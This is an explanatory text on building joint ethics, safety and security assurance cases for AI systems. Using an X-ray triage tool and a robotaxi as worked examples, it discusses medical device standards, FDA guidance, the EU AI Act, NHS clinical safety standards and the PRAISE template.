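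ISO 14971 counts benefits to an individual's health, patient management and public health. This list does not require the benefit to reach the people who bear the risk, so the company could defend this result by pointing to the overall fall in harm. To rule it out, the company would have to set a limit for each group before testing, for example that no group may be worse off than it was without the tool.

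### Bias as a cause of harm

AAMI TIR34971, a 2023 American guide published in Britain as BS/AAMI 34971, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning without adding requirements. For each step in the standard, it describes what can go wrong with a trained model, such as unrepresentative data, users who trust the output too much, and systems that keep changing as they learn.

Bias is one of the guide's main subjects. The guide treats it as something that can lead to harm, so it belongs in the risk management file alongside electrical faults and software bugs. If the company took its training images from outpatient clinics, where few patients had pacemakers, an engineer would record that as a cause, a low ranking as the hazardous situation, and a late diagnosis as the harm. A different kind of bias arises if the model learns to recognise the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients.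 It may then rank images by scanner and miss a collapsed lung on an image from the other machine.

This approach is limited because ISO 14971 is about harm, chiefly injury or damage to people's health. If the tool cut most patients' waits from four hours to one but left pacemaker patients waiting four, nobody would be worse off, so the risk file might show no new harm even though the benefits were unequal. The principle of fair sharing in Porter and colleagues' template would cover this inequality, and European law might too.

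### Security throughout the product's life

IEC 81001-5-1 sets out what a manufacturer of health software should do about security from the first design until support ends. The manufacturer has to define security requirements, analyse threats, follow secure design and coding practices, and test the product, including by trying to break into it. After release, the manufacturer has to handle reports of vulnerabilities and supply updates.

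The standard covers the developer's process for health software in general. A manufacturer can include an altered X-ray image in its threat analysis, but the standard does not specify how large an alteration the model must withstand, or for how many patients. Almost every clause is marked S, and hardly any are marked E.

### American law on security and draft guidance on fairness

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of "cyber devices" to include cybersecurity information when they apply to market a product. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The X-ray tool probably qualifies even if a hospital keeps it on an internal network, since the definition refers to the ability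 to connect.

The manufacturer must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the product, including those from other companies. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used image-processing library, the list shows at once whether the product contains that library.

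The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these duties. The FDA issued this final guidance on 3 February 2026. It replaced a June 2025 version, partly to match new rules on quality management, according to the professional society RAPS. Unlike section 524B, the guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. It names IEC 81001-5-1 as one framework they may use.

The FDA recommends a security risk assessment that is separate from the safety assessment under ISO 14971, because nobody can estimate the probability of an attack from past data. Security assessors instead consider exploitability, or how easily someone could use a weakness. Before a product reaches the market, they can assume the worst case for exploitability or justify a milder one. The agency advises manufacturers to assume that hospital networks are hostile and that an adversary can alter, drop or replay the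 data on them. For the X-ray tool, an adversary could change an image between the scanner and the model, or stop it from arriving.

Fairness depends more on the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software, which the agency had not finished. The FDA released a 67-page draft in January 2025, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. An early 2026 copy of the FDA's list of planned guidance still included the final version. The register's author should therefore mark the guidance "draft" until they find a final text. The FDA's guidance on planning changes to such software in advance is already final, and its current version dates from August 2025.

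In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and for different scanners and hospitals. Labels should state what data the developers used and where the model performs poorly. A cybersecurity section lists threats specific to AI, including poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs crafted to cause errors. It also treats bias as something an attacker might introduce or exploit, a connection regulators rarely make. In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells writes that the FDA increasingly expects developers to validate performance across representative populations and to address bias from the start. A manufacturer would be unwise to ignore the draft just because it is not final.

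One binding rule on subgroups already applies to products like this one. The federal regulation on software that triages radiology images requires manufacturers to use a test set with enough cases from important cohorts to estimate performance in each. Its examples of cohorts are clinical and technical, such as associated diseases and the way staff acquired the image. Pacemaker patients fit that description well, but ethnic groups fit it less clearly, so the draft would add something for them.

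### Two European laws, one assessment

To sell the X-ray tool in the EU, the company needs a certificate under the medical device regulation of 2017. The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and to set minimum IT security measures. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

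The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. An AI product counts as high-risk if it falls under one of the product laws listed in the Act and needs an outside assessment under that law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that the high-risk category includes AI-enabled medical devices.

#### What the four main articles require

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The process resembles that in ISO 14971, but it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A ranking that keeps pacemaker patients waiting while everyone else moves ahead could therefore need attention as possible discrimination, even if no one's health suffers.

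Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for bias, which may require sensitive information such as patients' ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows this under strict conditions. The company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, are inadequate for the purpose, and no other party may have access. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. Since the company cannot repeat the test after deletion, the assurance case should preserve the results for each group and the method behind them.

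Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, avoid over-relying on them and override their output. Oversight works less well for a ranking tool, because a radiologist can correct an image ranked too high when she opens it but won't see one ranked too low until she reaches it. The two-hour limit on waiting would help the patient whose image is too low more than the ability to override the ranking would.

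Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity requirements cover attacks that manipulate training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A deliberately altered X-ray is therefore a cybersecurity issue, even if the attacker never touches the model's code. Regulation 155 left unclear whether the same was true of altered inputs to the robotaxi.

#### What the Omnibus changed

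These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain on the list of products to which the AI Act applies directly. Machinery moved to a second list of products, for which the requirements will come through the sector's own law.

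A single assessment covers both laws. The notified body that examines the tool under device law also checks it against the AI Act's requirements, provided the body meets certain conditions. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, complained that almost two years available for setting up national designation procedures had gone largely unused. If too few bodies are designated in time, manufacturers could have their evidence ready but no notified body to review it.

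The European Union also allowed for reductions in overlapping duties. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply separately. By the same date, it must publish guidelines on combining the two laws' risk and quality systems. Products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but this doesn't help medical devices, which that Act excludes.

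A tool on the market before August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer may keep selling units of the same model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, which might include tools for some public hospitals, must still comply by August 2030. The exemption could discourage manufacturers from fixing flaws in their tools. If authorities treat retraining as a significant change, a company that retrains its model with added pacemaker images to correct a bias takes on all the new duties, while a competitor that leaves its model alone doesn't.

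#### Unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are European standards that, once listed in the EU's Official Journal, give manufacturers who follow them a presumption of compliance with the law. The European standards bodies were late with the ones for the AI Act, which the EU gave as one reason for the postponement. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and product law together. ISO 14971 has a harmonised European version under the medical device regulation, but following it isn't enough to satisfy Article 9, which also covers fundamental rights. For now, the company has to justify its compliance from the text of the AI Act, and the register should record which standards are still missing.

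#### A possible move into device law

The relationship between the AI Act and the medical device rules may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to the device rules and to the AI Act's list of products. According to RAPS, Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said that device law would take precedence and absorb the AI Act's requirements for medical AI. The industry association MedTech Europe wants a single pathway and sees the revision as its next chance to get one, after the member states' preference for parallel duties prevailed in the Omnibus. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union.

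Team-NB argues that developers must do the same things whichever law contains the requirements. That may be true of the technical requirements, but the move could affect who can see the evidence. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. Article 77 is not one of the few provisions that apply to products on the second list. Unless the revised device law created a similar right, an equality body investigating the pacemaker patients' complaint would have to rely on any other powers it had.

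### England's clinical safety cases

In addition to medical device approval, the health service in England requires something close to a conventional safety case, under two standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it.

Under DCB0129, the supplier of the X-ray tool would provide a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to show in the log how they detected, evaluated, reduced and monitored each hazard. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the product.

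The hospital then does its own assessment under DCB0160, which matters because the manufacturer doesn't know how the department works. For example, the manufacturer might assume that somebody watches the list all night, while the hospital knows that one radiologist covers three sites after midnight and that a low ranking at 2 a.m. can mean a wait until morning.

NHS England describes both standards as mandatory, but health and care bodies currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 would allow future versions to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers. The current versions date from 2018.

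The standards are now under review. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups. Participants supported keeping the requirements mandatory and identified gaps in areas including AI governance and digital inclusion. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England. Until NHS England publishes revised standards, the register should list the 2018 versions as current.

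The consultation dealt with fairness, AI and cybersecurity in separate questions. On fairness, it gave the example of pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger to measure oxygen in the blood and need to work on every skin tone. It asked whether safety assessments should explicitly include accessibility, and one possible answer was that other legislation already covers this. On security, NHS England listed risks that might need clinical assurance, such as stolen data, altered data and long system failures. An altered X-ray would count as altered data, but nothing in the list would prompt a clinical safety officer to find out which patients the alteration endangers.

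### Where the files divide

The table shows how the evidence for the X-ray tool is split. Reviewers' titles vary between companies, so it lists typical roles for the manufacturer's own staff.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Fairness evidence and its reviewers | Security evidence and its reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, with AAMI TIR34971/BS 34971 | Current standard; the guide is advisory | Risk management file; clinical and data specialists | Included only if someone transfers it from the security file |
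| IEC 81001-5-1 | Current standard | Little or none | Development and test records; security engineers |
| Section 524B and FDA cybersecurity guidance | Law since 2023; guidance final, February 2026 | Patient harm in general | Security risk report and software bill of materials; FDA |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft of January 2025; final version still planned in early 2026 | Performance by subgroup and labelling; FDA | Separate part on cybersecurity, including AI threats; FDA |
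| EU medical device regulation and AI Act | Device regulation applies; high-risk AI duties from August 2028 | Articles 9 and 10; notified body, with access for equality bodies | Article 15; notified body |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | 2018 versions current, under review | Hazard log, though inclusion is a known gap; clinical safety officers | Largely other NHS schemes, such as the data security and protection toolkit |

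Each file can be sound on its own while the two together miss a failure that affects one group of patients. Suppose the company retrains its model, and on ordinary images the tool now gives a low ranking to 5% of urgent cases, both for patients with pacemakers and for those without. The company records in the fairness file that the gap has closed. The security engineers then alter the test images slightly, as an attacker on the hospital network might. The rate of low rankings rises to 10% for patients without pacemakers and to 60% for those with them, who make up a tenth of the total. The engineers report only the average, (0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 15%, so the 60% rate appears in neither file.

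### Joining them

The most useful connection is in the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, which recommends that a submission describe how the manufacturer transfers security risks into the safety assessment. The manufacturer can extend that method by recording which groups each transferred threat affects, then repeating its subgroup tests on the altered images and comparing the results with the limits it set under ISO 14971. The altered image then has the same entry number in the threat model, the risk file and the hazard log, so each reviewer can trace it to the others' evidence.

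The earlier calculation multiplied probabilities to get 3.9 harmed patients a year, but an attack has no reliable probability to multiply. If the company assumes that every attack succeeds, almost no product passes, since an adversary with full control of the network could reverse the queue. A more workable approach is to calculate the harm to each group if the attack succeeds, and to argue separately that the defences make success difficult. Someone must still judge how much difficulty is enough, and the company should record that judgement and who made it instead of inventing a probability.

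Defences can also create unfairness. The FDA advises manufacturers to check that a control for one type of risk doesn't introduce another. The company might protect images with digital signatures and have the tool reject any that lack one. If the department's portable scanner is too old to sign images, the tool will disproportionately reject images of patients too ill to stand. The tool would pass its security test, but the sickest patients would lose their place in the queue. Sending unsigned images straight to a radiologist would avoid this, provided the department has enough staff to read them.

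Privacy law complicates the joint test. Manufacturers often hire outsiders to attack their products, but Article 4a doesn't let them share sensitive data such as ethnicity with those outsiders. The outsiders can instead return the tool's rankings under coded case numbers, which the manufacturer's authorised staff can match to the groups. Article 4a may not cover this work at all. The manufacturer could argue that an attack which harms one group more than others reveals a bias likely to affect health, but it should get legal advice before relying on that argument.

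The two-hour limit protects a patient whose image is low in the queue, whether the cause is a training gap, a software bug or an attack, so it belongs in all of the files. It has to run separately from the model and take its time from a clock that an attacker on the network can't change. The hospital then has to confirm, in its own safety case under DCB0160, that a radiologist will be there to read the image when it reaches the top.

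## Building one argument for ethics, safety and security

A shared entry number lets a reviewer match an altered X-ray in the security file with the same image in the risk file. The developer also needs to state what the files must prove together, as one top claim supported by the evidence on ethics, safety and security. PRAISE, the template from Porter and colleagues, has such a claim for ethics, and other methods link it to the engineering. Security is harder to fit into this argument, because an attacker can deny one group a service or deceive its users without hurting anyone.

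### PRAISE, step by step

The top claim in PRAISE is that using a system for its intended purpose in its intended context will be ethically acceptable, so that no affected group could reasonably reject its deployment. Porter and colleagues based the claim on use rather than design because people can misuse a well-designed system, while good use cannot make up for unethical development. The robotaxi company has to describe the purpose, the car, the streets and the people on them, and the claim applies only to what the company describes. If the fleet later moves to a suburb with few buses and many schools, the company needs a new argument.

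The justice argument is directly beneath the top claim and draws on separate arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy. The company works from the bottom up, starting with benefits. For each group, it records what kind of benefit to expect, how likely the benefit is, how much it matters to that group, and how the company will check that it lasts. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The company therefore needs evidence to claim cleaner air as a benefit, for example that the electric taxis replace diesel cars and not bus journeys.

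The company then does the same for harms, which it defines much more broadly than a safety engineer normally would. Besides collisions, the list includes anxiety, filming by the cars' cameras, lost work for taxi drivers and exploitation in the supply chain. Porter and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to measure many of these or how much of each is tolerable.

The autonomy argument covers two kinds of control. Rational control means that the system does not manipulate or deceive people, that it responds to the considerations they would want it to, and that they can give or refuse informed consent. For instance, a lone passenger at night may not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party, even if sharing the ride would be efficient. Physical control means that people can stop or avoid a car that malfunctions. Since a company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, Porter and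 colleagues accept consent from trusted regulators on pedestrians' behalf. That seems a weak form of consent, because a regulator may have approved the car based on its collision risk without considering whether residents wanted it there.

Each of the three arguments produces a matrix of groups and entries. The table combines small versions of all three matrices for the robotaxi, with illustrative contents.

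| Affected group | Benefits | Residual risks | Limits on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Fares 20% below those of ordinary taxis; average wait of 4 minutes | One injury per 5 million km | Cannot choose the route, but can stop the car with a button |
| Wheelchair users in the city centre | None: no car has a ramp, and collisions are no rarer than before | Detector misses 0.3% of them, against 0.1% of all pedestrians | Cannot avoid meeting the cars |
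| Child pedestrians | Fewer collisions than with human drivers | Detector misses 0.15% of them | Cannot give informed consent |
| Local taxi drivers | None | Loss of a quarter of their fares | No say in the decision to deploy |
| Other residents | Cleaner air | Filming by the cars' cameras | Cannot opt out of the filming |

#### Is the distribution fair?

In the justice argument, the company has to show that the overall distribution of benefits, risks and limits on choice is equitable. It first removes unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea Porter and colleagues take from Hansson. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation or a larger benefit. If the company cannot remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that it should not deploy the system.

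Two rows in the table fail this check. Taxi drivers lose income and gain nothing, so the company might pay to retrain them. Wheelchair users bear risk without benefit, so the company might fit ramps to 10 of its 100 cars and retrain the detector.

Next, the company checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. If idle cars are scattered at random and drive at similar speeds, the average wait for the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cars. With a tenth as many suitable cars, wheelchair users would wait √10, or about 3.2, times as long as other passengers, roughly 13 minutes instead of 4. Wheelchair users now benefit from the system, so it passes the check on roles, but they still get much worse service from a fleet that was supposed to improve mobility. Forty cars with ramps would cut their wait to about 6 minutes.

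In the last step, a team from several disciplines meets the affected groups or their representatives. They use reflective equilibrium, a method best known from the philosopher John Rawls, and move back and forth between general principles, practical facts such as cost, and their judgements about particular cases. They adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Rawls also suggested imagining that you don't know your own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a real meeting could do this, and would rather hold them to the shared aim of finding terms they can justify to one another. Porter and colleagues also want the most vulnerable groups included, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on that aim.

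I expect most disputes to be about the word "reasonable", the hardest part of PRAISE to audit. If the taxi drivers insist on compensation the company says it can't afford, someone has to judge whether their objection is reasonable, and the company is badly placed to do so.

Leaving groups out can also make a matrix look fair, and Porter and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can become "wilful myopia". The table above, for example, omits the people who labelled the detector's training images.

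Transparency supports all of these arguments. It covers the company's decisions, such as why it chose a dataset, and the system's workings and outputs. Porter and colleagues take their standard for good communication from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose four maxims require information to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. A control-room operator with ten seconds to act needs a warning that rain is degrading the camera, while an investigator needs the history of the training data.

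### Do principles change anything?

Munn argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because their authors leave contested words such as "fairness" undefined and don't explain how to resolve conflicts between the principles. They are isolated because engineers learn and work without them, and toothless because nobody enforces them. Munn would prefer detailed work, such as investigating where a dataset came from and how good it is.

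Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms and has a place for trade-offs, and that the detailed work Munn wants would fit within the argument about harm. On enforcement, they expect that as ethics enters regulation, companies will find it harder to ignore. They don't claim that principles are sufficient, or even that these particular ones are necessary.

The reply to the first objection is only partly convincing. The check on roles is definite enough that a fleet without ramps would fail it, but the meaning of "equitable" and "undue" still depends on the judgment of the people taking part. The reply on enforcement relies on a prediction. Of the rules for the robotaxi and the runway tool, the European aviation agency's ethics-based assessment comes closest to requiring an ethics argument, and it is still a proposal.

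Whether PRAISE can answer the criticism that it is isolated depends on whether developers can use it on real products. Porter and colleagues proposed three signs of success: that people can complete the argument in practice, that it uncovers issues other methods miss, and that it leads to concrete changes. A first trial applied PRAISE to Dora, a voice agent that the company Ufonia makes for clinical conversations with patients. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* describes how the centre and Ufonia evaluated the template by building an ethics assurance case for Dora, and presents the result as an example of how PRAISE could work in real settings. This is evidence for the first sign, though it comes from the centre that promotes the method and the company that makes the product. A trial by an outside team, with patients free to object, would be a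 harder test of whether PRAISE uncovers issues other methods miss and leads to concrete changes.

### Linking the ethics to the neural network

Nobody can test a neural network directly for "unjustified harm". The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument by Habli and colleagues works step by step from that concern to claims that can be tested. It places PRAISE at the top and supports it with two safety templates, SACE for the whole system and AMLAS for a machine learning model with a specific purpose. If the system uses a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, a further argument covers that model.

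The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers must support this claim both inside and outside the intended operating conditions. They identify hazardous situations, set safety requirements to deal with them, and refine those requirements as the design becomes more detailed. The requirements can include protections such as backup sensors, runtime monitors and human oversight. For the robotaxi, the hazard of driving towards an unseen person might lead to a requirement to detect pedestrians at 30 metres, along with a second sensor that can trigger braking independently.

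AMLAS applies once the engineers have assigned a requirement to the model. Its top claim is that the model satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. The argument covers six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A requirement to recognise wheelchair users at 30 metres therefore affects both the images the developers collect and the tests they run.

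Habli and colleagues describe how a hazard in intensive care changed the training of a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm patients with sepsis. The system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers added a penalty to the training objective for dose changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with larger penalties for larger changes. They also gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, the system recommended a large change in 8% of cases.

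That is a large improvement, but the rate is still nearly three times the clinicians'. The model-level argument therefore can't support the safety claim by itself, and the system-level argument would need something like a doctor's approval for every large change. The ethics argument also has to take account of test results. If the robotaxi's engineers cannot get the detector's miss rate for wheelchair users below 0.2%, they should record that figure in the matrix so that wheelchair users' representatives can decide whether the ramps and other benefits justify it.

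### Other starting points

PRAISE comes with its own principles, whereas Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, let the developer choose an ethical position within the limits of human rights law. They use an assurance case to show that the vehicle's safety requirements carry out that position. They separate engineering ethics, which concerns the developers' professional conduct, from implemented ethics, which concerns how the vehicle's behaviour balances risks; an honest and careful team can still build a car that shifts danger onto cyclists.

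Menon and Alexander's concern with balance comes from a gap in the British test for acceptable risk. Several designs can each reduce the total risk as low as is reasonably practicable while dividing it differently. Suppose one design would injure two passengers and eight pedestrians a year, and another six passengers and four pedestrians. Both injure ten people, and if neither total can reasonably be reduced, both pass the test, which gives no basis for choosing between them. Menon and Alexander want the developer to state which division it prefers and why.

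Menon and Alexander's method makes the choice visible but doesn't ensure that it is fair. They cite findings that potential customers prefer a car that prioritises its passengers' safety over other people's. A company could adopt that preference as its ethical position and produce a flawless argument that the car implements it. Under PRAISE, the company would still have to justify the result to the eight pedestrians. The two approaches work well together if the company uses PRAISE to choose the division and Menon and Alexander's method to trace it into the design.

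*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts from users' requirements on ethics, and adds evidence that the system meets them and validation by ethics experts or regulators. Zhou and Chen apply this approach to a system that shortlists job applicants. Starting from users' specific concerns avoids vague questionnaires, but it could miss people who never use the product. For example, a robotaxi company that asked its passengers about ethics would hear about privacy and fares, but perhaps not about wheelchair users who can't get into the car.

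PRAISE could use a method from E-LENS. Zhou and Chen build the E-LENS assurance case with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety method in which analysts define unacceptable losses and then look for control actions that could lead to them. These losses can include unfairness as well as deaths. An analyst can therefore treat "one district gets no taxis" as a loss and look for its possible causes, including a deliberate attack.

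### Assuming an attacker

A safety case written without attackers in mind can be wrong even if every test result in it is genuine. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) re-examine, claim by claim, an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. They argue that the hazards stay the same, but judgements about how likely those hazards are to cause an accident may change.

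The top-level claim in the original case is that the device delivers its service properly. To account for an attacker, the context for that claim has to describe who might attack and with what resources. The case also needs new claims that the device keeps sensitive information confidential and that it doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems.

The original case then has two parts, one about the present and one about the future. The part about the future covered events such as component failures, and now has to cover malicious events too. Attackers also improve, so a defence that is adequate today may become inadequate before the equipment wears out. A robotaxi with a sound engine may have to leave service early because its security chip is outdated.

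Some claims keep their wording but need much more evidence. The claim that a system is configured correctly, for example, may now require independent checks and tighter control over who can change settings. The claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one the evaluators tested becomes especially important. For the pedestrian detector, this means showing that each car runs the same model parameters as the tested version, since someone could replace the parameter file during an update.

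The evidence itself may be untrustworthy, because someone could have rigged a software tool to insert malicious code or to leave a fault unreported. Security measures can also conflict with safety, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect compromises between them. A password on the taxi's remote-stop command would keep intruders out, but it could delay an operator in an emergency. By the end of the exercise, a significant part of the safety case has to deal with security explicitly.

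#### PAS 11281 and the golf cart

The British code of practice PAS 11281, published in 2018, applies this thinking to connected vehicles and the systems around them. It covers security policy and culture, development, maintaining defences, handling incidents, safe and secure design, and contributing to the security of the wider world. It also explains that security can change which systems matter to safety. For example, a booking server could contribute to a collision if an attacker used it to reach the cars.

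The TIGARS project tried the code on a modified golf cart designed as a taxi for private land. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports that the cart's development had addressed security only in a preliminary way, and predicts that industry will find the code challenging. The cart was a research prototype, so a commercial vehicle might do better.

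The team also analysed the cart's hazards with an attacker in mind. Safety engineers and security specialists considered what would happen if each flow of data between components stopped or changed. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge, since anyone can buy a car and practise on it. For a missing camera image, they listed hardware failure and tampering with the lens as possible causes. Either could make the cart stop needlessly, which is dangerous in the middle of a junction. Existing protections included a cross-check with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The team recommended automatic checks on the camera feed and image quality.

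Separate laboratory tests showed that a single brake instruction forced the cart to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The engineers proposed requiring several consecutive brake signals before the cart brakes. This would probably hinder an attacker who could insert only one false signal, but it would also delay braking for a real pedestrian. The safety case would therefore have to justify the number of signals required.

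In the project's overview volume, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend that key claims address ethical principles and, separately, that developers consider security at every stage of innovation. The published extract from the hazard analysis has columns for causes, hazards and mitigations but none for the group at risk. With such a column, the team could have asked whether a dirty or damaged lens hides some pedestrians more than others.

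### When an attack targets fairness or choice

Porter and colleagues' summary of what each principle covers lists security under avoiding harm, alongside safety and privacy. This grouping works for many attacks. For example, if a printed pattern makes the detector miss wheelchair users, the residual risk matrix records the danger and the justice argument shows who bears it.

Suppose an attacker sends the fleet false reports of road closures in one poor district, and the taxis stop going there. Nobody is injured. The company may notice the drop in trips afterwards, because the beneficence argument requires it to monitor whether benefits last. A careful team might also record the threat under economic exclusion, which is on PRAISE's list of possible harms. But the benefits matrix would still show that residents of the district have a taxi service. During the attack they have none, while taxis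 passing along the district's edges still put them at risk. The justice argument is supposed to rule out this combination of roles, in which people bear risk without benefiting.

The argument that the system respects passengers' autonomy has a similar gap. An attacker who takes over the screen in the car could tell passengers that the stop button is out of order. They may still arrive safely, but they will have lost the ability to leave during the trip. The company's evidence that the system doesn't deceive people might be a review of its own messages, which doesn't cover messages that someone else inserts.

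The cleaner solution is for the company to keep the three matrices and apply the method of Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud to all of them, re-examining each entry on the assumption of an attack. An alternative is to count every lost benefit and every loss of control as a harm. That would leave the template unchanged, but the same loss would appear in two matrices, and it would be harder to tell groups that only bear risk from groups that also benefit. The fragment below shows the first approach in Goal Structuring Notation, the charting method for assurance cases, with illustrative limits.

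| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Benefits, residual risks and limits on choice are equitably distributed among the affected groups, in normal operation and during the attacks in C2. |
| C1 | Context | The operational design domain and the list of affected groups |
| C2 | Context | The threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each matrix, with an added column for attacks, and then over the three together |
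| G2 | Goal, on benefits | No attack keeps the service out of any district for more than two hours. |
| G3 | Goal, on harm | During an attack, the detector misses at most 1% of any group, and no group more than twice as often as pedestrians overall. |
| G4 | Goal, on autonomy | Passengers can stop the car and get out, even if an attacker controls its screens and network. |
| G5 | Goal, on the whole distribution | No affected group could reasonably reject the deployment, given the entries for normal operation and for attacks. |
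| Sn1 | Solution for G2 | Simulated attacks on the booking and routing systems, with waiting times by district |
| Sn2 | Solution for G3 | Detector results on attacked images, reported by group |
| Sn3 | Solution for G4 | Tests of a stop button and door release that work without the network |
| Sn4 | Solution for G5 | Record of the groups' deliberation, including unresolved objections |

G1 rests on S1, which leads to the four goals beneath it. Because C2 applies to everything under G1, the company can't support G4 with a test in which nobody interferes with the car. G3 needs both of its limits. A detector that missed half of every group would meet the second limit, because its miss rate would be the same for all of them. The first limit alone would allow a detector to miss 1% of wheelchair users but only 0.1% of most other pedestrians.

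A critical reader would examine C2 most closely, because the claim does not cover attacks that the threat model leaves out, however unfair their effects. The reader would also check that the company completed the attack columns with its defences switched on, because defences can themselves limit choice. For example, if the company made every passenger scan their face to keep hijackers out, that requirement would belong in the autonomy matrix.

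The deliberation behind G5 conflicts with security. Representatives of wheelchair users can't judge the deployment without knowing how much an attack would raise the users' risk, but an attacker could use a published table of miss rates by group to find out whom the detector protects least. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can work against security, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud warn that leaked design details can help an attacker. The company could give the full results to the regulator and the representatives in confidence, and publish only whether each group is within the limits. The representatives would then need their own technical adviser, because they couldn't ask the public to check the figures.

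## Turning ethical claims into requirements that can be tested

The limits in that fragment, such as missing at most 1% of any group, are invented. A real company has to derive its limits from the principles it claims to follow, and published principles often give little help. Zhou and Chen cite a finding that 75% of ethical frameworks for AI contain only general principles with very little detail. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, point out that ethics has no easy yes-or-no answers, because most dilemmas depend on a context that may change. A test has to end in a yes or a no, so someone must make a series of choices to get from the principle to the test.

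Here are the steps, using children and the robotaxi's pedestrian detector as an illustration.

1. **Name the affected group.** "Children" is too loose for a test. The company might define the group as people under 1.4 metres tall, because it can estimate height from an image, but this includes some adults and leaves out most twelve-year-olds.
2. **State the harm or the limit on choice.** A child steps into the road, the detector misses her, and the car hits her.
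3. **Choose a measure.** The company counts the share of such encounters in which the detector fails to report the child by the time she is 30 metres away.
4. **Set a threshold.** The detector may miss at most 2.5% of children, by day and, separately, at night.
5. **Record who agreed to it.** The record gives names and dates, the evidence these people saw, and any objections they still had.
6. **Keep the link to the principle.** A numbered entry connects the test to the threshold, the harm and the principle. An engineer who later wants to relax 2.5% to 4% can then see why the limit exists and who has to agree.

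Choosing the measure and the threshold requires the most ethical judgement, although both can look like technical details once they are in a test plan.

### The missing requirement in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her almost six seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

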